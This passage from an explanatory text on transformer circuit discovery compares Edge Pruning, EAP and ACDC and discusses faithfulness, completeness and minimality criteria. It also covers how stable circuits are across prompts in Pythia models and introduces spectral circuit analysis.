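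Training with edge masks alone often left too many edges on. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore gave each sender its own mask, which multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges. Training can then remove a useless component in one step instead of edge by edge.

They compared the methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates. Each method ran on a single H100 processor, and each circuit had about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 1,100.

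| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. EAP is by far the fastest with few prompts, but its time grows in proportion to their number. Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so it takes little longer with 100,000 prompts than with 200. ACDC was too slow to run on the larger set.

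Edge Pruning's advantage depends on the task. On varied IOI prompts, it needed 1.2% of the edges to match an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The gap between the methods was much smaller with a single IOI template, or when the model only had to choose "he" or "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one by one, or estimating their effects from gradients, works well enough on such simple tasks.

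A trained mask may fit only the prompts it was trained on. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on separate prompts, including 36,084 for IOI, whereas earlier studies often used the same prompts to find and test a circuit. A harder problem is that training could find a set of edges that gives the right outputs in a different way from the full model. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the known circuits in two small compiled transformers, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

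They also used the method on CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one circuit on prompts that gave only an instruction and another on prompts that included three worked examples.

| Edges left on | Number of edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
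| Circuit from instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit from prompts with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Two random sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so an overlap of 653 is strong evidence that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. Each circuit also works on the other kind of prompt, though it loses several percentage points. A circuit of a thousand edges is still hard to understand, and Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of it.

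Training masks for a model of this size takes a lot of compute, so it would help to remove some edges first with a faster method. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) score all edges with EAP, discard only those with very low scores, and then run Edge Pruning on the rest. For IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 6% of edges on, this took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The logit difference was 3.42, compared with 3.48 for Edge Pruning alone and 3.13 for EAP alone. The KL divergence was practically the same with and without the first step (0.188 and 0.190).

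The low cutoff is important because Edge Pruning can't bring back an edge that EAP has discarded. When EAP chose a small circuit by itself, it missed some of the S-Inhibition heads, while the hybrid kept all four. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and model and did not tune the cutoff, so it is unclear how many edges one could safely discard in a model like CodeLlama-13B, where the saving would matter most.

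### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a finished circuit. Here $F(M)$ is the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ is the average when only the circuit $C$ is on. For a set of components $K$, $M \setminus K$ and $C \setminus K$ are the model and the circuit with $K$ switched off.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model, so this gap should be small:

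$$\big|F(M) - F(C)\big|$$

For the IOI circuit, $F(M)$ is 3.56 and $F(C)$ about 3.1. The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference.

Completeness requires the two to stay alike when parts of the circuit are missing. For every set $K$ within $C$, this gap should be small:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

This criterion accounts for redundancy. A version of the IOI circuit without backup heads could still be faithful, because the backups contribute less while the Name Movers are on. But the full model still performs well when the Name Movers are switched off, while the reduced circuit would have nothing to replace them.

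The 26 heads in the circuit form about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues searched for subsets whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently, and found some that left a gap as large as 3.09. This is almost the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit and the model can behave very differently after certain removals. The search deliberately looked for the worst case, and other removals leave smaller gaps. But later work found missing parts, including the heads and positions that Zhang and colleagues added to reproduce the model's mistakes.

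Minimality requires every component to have a use. For each component $v$ in $C$, there should be some set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which this change is large:

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

Including $K$ lets the test detect the contribution of backup heads. Removing a backup head from the intact circuit may have little effect, but removing it after the Name Movers are gone can have a large one.

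Later papers use similar names for other quantities. Makou and colleagues define minimality as the share of edges that are in the circuit. They test necessity by removing the circuit from the model and measuring the accuracy of what remains. That accuracy was zero for 69 of their 75 circuits and at most 0.44% for the others. This shows that the model can't do the task without those edges, but not that the circuit is complete. For example, an IOI circuit that omits the backup heads would probably pass this test, because the backup heads left in the model would have no S-Inhibition heads to steer them away from the repeated name.

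Averages can also hide errors. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 higher than the full model's on half of the prompts and 2 lower on the other half, the averages match and the circuit gets a perfect faithfulness score. Makou and colleagues cite several 2024 studies on related problems. Miller and colleagues showed that average scores can hide failures on individual prompts, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found harmless-looking inputs on which the IOI circuit fails systematically. Shi and colleagues developed statistical tests for circuits, and many published circuits did not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

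A circuit can still be useful if it fails a strict test, because one that recovers 87% of an effect is clearly not a random set of heads. Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets. This is a low standard, since most random sets probably contain no complete path for the task. Meeting it supports the claim that a circuit matters, but not the much stronger claim that it explains everything.

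### The same circuit under different tests

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues showed that a published circuit's score also depends on how the researcher switches off the rest of the model. They varied whether the test removes nodes or edges, whether it does so at every token position or only at chosen ones, and whether it replaces the removed values with averages or with values from other prompts. Each of these choices can change the score considerably, though papers often treat them as technical details.

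The choice between nodes and edges determines how many unselected connections stay on. Makou and colleagues found a gap of 85 percentage points between the two kinds of test in their largest model and 22 points in their smallest. They measured it on the edges shared by their circuits for different types of input. Keeping only these edges gave an accuracy of 12% to 62%, depending on the model, while keeping all outgoing edges of the same senders gave 51% to 99%.

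Token positions have a similar effect. A test that leaves the IOI circuit's heads on at every token, instead of only where they have a role, keeps far more of the model. The score may be higher because the extra positions help, or lower because some of them work against the right answer, but either way the test evaluates a different circuit from the one Wang and colleagues described.

The replacement values can matter just as much. When the edges outside the circuit carried counterfactual values, Makou and colleagues' circuits reached average accuracies of 42% to 96%, depending on the model. With average values instead, the range was 14% to 68%. With zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell almost to chance.

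Part of this drop follows from how the researchers chose the edges. Their counterfactual prompt differs from the original only in its last five tokens. Before those tokens, the model computes the same values in both runs, so an edge carries the right information whether it is on or off. ACDC could therefore remove an edge that mattered only there without changing the output. Setting the removed edges to zero deletes the information that the counterfactual run had supplied.

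The scores are still meaningful, because each combination of choices tests something specific, such as whether these edges are enough for the model to choose between two names when the rest of it still processes the grammar. But Miller and colleagues' result means that "87% faithful" is incomplete without a description of the test, and that comparing scores from papers with different tests gives little evidence about which circuit is better.

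### Many circuits for one task

Even with a fixed test, a search may not find the same circuit twice. Makou and colleagues studied this by changing only the words in their copying task. They divided words into four groups by how often they occur in the training data, added a mixed group, and extracted three circuits for each group in each of five models. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

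| Model | Edges in the graph | Average edges in a circuit | Overlap, same word group | Overlap, different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 409 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 1,407 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 3,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 915 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2,277 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Two circuits for different word groups overlap slightly less than two circuits for the same group, and the difference is statistically reliable. Someone who had extracted only one circuit per group might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words differently.

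To test that interpretation, Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five groups' circuits and added the edges specific to one group. The improvement on the other groups was 81% to 97% as large as on the group the added edges came from, whereas edges that handled rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. The specific edges alone had zero accuracy, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three extractions. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five groups recovered almost all of a circuit's accuracy.

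Circuits from the same group also differed in their edges without performing worse. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three extractions, but a circuit from one extraction performed as well on another extraction's prompts as on its own.

Redundancy may explain this. When either of two connections is enough, a search keeps one and drops the other, and a small change in the prompts can reverse the choice. Most of the edges that ACDC kept for only one word group were borderline in this way. When Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by their EAP-IG scores, 59% to 84% of these edges, depending on the model, fell outside a circuit of the same size, compared with 20% to 32% of the edges common to all groups. They also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who listed every possible circuit in small networks trained on logical functions and found many that reproduced the network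 without error.

Makou and colleagues checked whether the tests can detect real differences, using small transformers trained either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, they switched off whole groups of components and confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLPs. ACDC's circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore distinguish separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

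The study has other limits. ACDC used only one batch of prompts per circuit, with 256 prompts for the smallest model and 64 for the largest, so some of the instability in larger models could come from the smaller sample. The graph also merges each head's query, key and value into one input, so two circuits with the same edges might still use them differently. A shorter replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer between word groups, but all the models belong to one family.

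A practical way to get a usable circuit is to extract several and keep the edges that most of them share. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on the copying task by about five percentage points. They recommend at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. The resulting set of edges is more stable, but it will still be missing any edge that is often replaced by an equally good substitute.

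### Whether position changes the result

These circuits don't distinguish between token positions, so they would look identical even if two word groups used the same edge at different tokens.

Makou and colleagues therefore recalculated the EAP-IG scores separately for each token. The scores were necessarily zero before the last five tokens, and between 64% and 74% of the total was at the final token, where the model makes its prediction. For each edge that two circuits shared, they then compared how its score was spread over the last five tokens, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical patterns.

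Similarity was between 0.981 and 0.995 for circuits from the same word group, depending on the model, and between 0.978 and 0.990 for circuits from different groups. The difference is tiny but statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency slightly affects where the model uses an edge.

This can't show whether the small shift has any function. Testing that would require extracting circuits by deciding separately at each position which edges to keep, as Haklay and colleagues did, and then testing those circuits on the other word groups. The copying task is also an easy case, because only five positions can differ and most of the effect is at one of them. Summing the scores over positions cancelled 7% to 13% of their total size here, and the loss could be greater in ordinary sentences, where an edge may have different roles at different words.

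### Single prompts, and a method without counterfactuals

Averaging over prompts may create part of the problem, because a circuit for the whole task can combine edges that never work together on any one prompt. *Query Circuits* (2025) instead looks for the circuit behind one answer to one prompt. This avoids mixing mechanisms from different prompts, but several sets of edges may still be sufficient to produce the same answer. Researchers also need to test the circuit on other prompts to find out whether it applies to them.

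*Beyond Patching* criticises patching's reliance on matched prompts, because different prompt designs can give different circuits for the same behaviour, and a circuit found with one template may fail on a paraphrase. The paper proposes spectral circuit analysis, which uses several paraphrases of each prompt instead of a counterfactual.

1. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases. Features that depend on the wording tend to cancel, while those that belong to the task remain.
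2. Divide the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in each layer. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by how consistent the gradients in its block are, multiplied by its share of the block's main directions.

For a component $u$ in block $B$, the score is

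$$I(u) \;\propto\; \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_{i,B}}{\lVert g_{i,B} \rVert} \right\rVert \cdot \frac{\lVert U_u \rVert_F^2}{n_u}$$

where $g_{i,B}$ is the block's averaged gradient for prompt $i$, $U_u$ the part of the main directions that falls on the weights of $u$, and $n_u$ the number of those weights. The first factor is 1 if the gradients for all prompts point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel. The division by $n_u$ stops large matrices from scoring highly just because of their size.

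*Beyond Patching* reports results comparable to or better than those of the EAP methods on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it reports that the ten top-ranked heads are all in the published circuit.

The criticism of matched prompts is justified, and the evidence on replacement values supports it. But choosing the counterfactual also lets a researcher choose which information to test, and researchers lose that control with a method that doesn't use counterfactuals. Such a method still depends on the researcher's choices, since someone has to write the paraphrases and pick a loss, which for IOI compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one. The paper also still relies on patching to evaluate its rankings, replacing the top components with their values on corrupted prompts.

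Spectral analysis is also narrower in scope. In GPT-2 small, it ranks 144 heads and 24 MLP matrices but does not score any of the 32,491 edges. It represents each head only by its value and output weights, leaving out the query and key weights that determine where the head attends.
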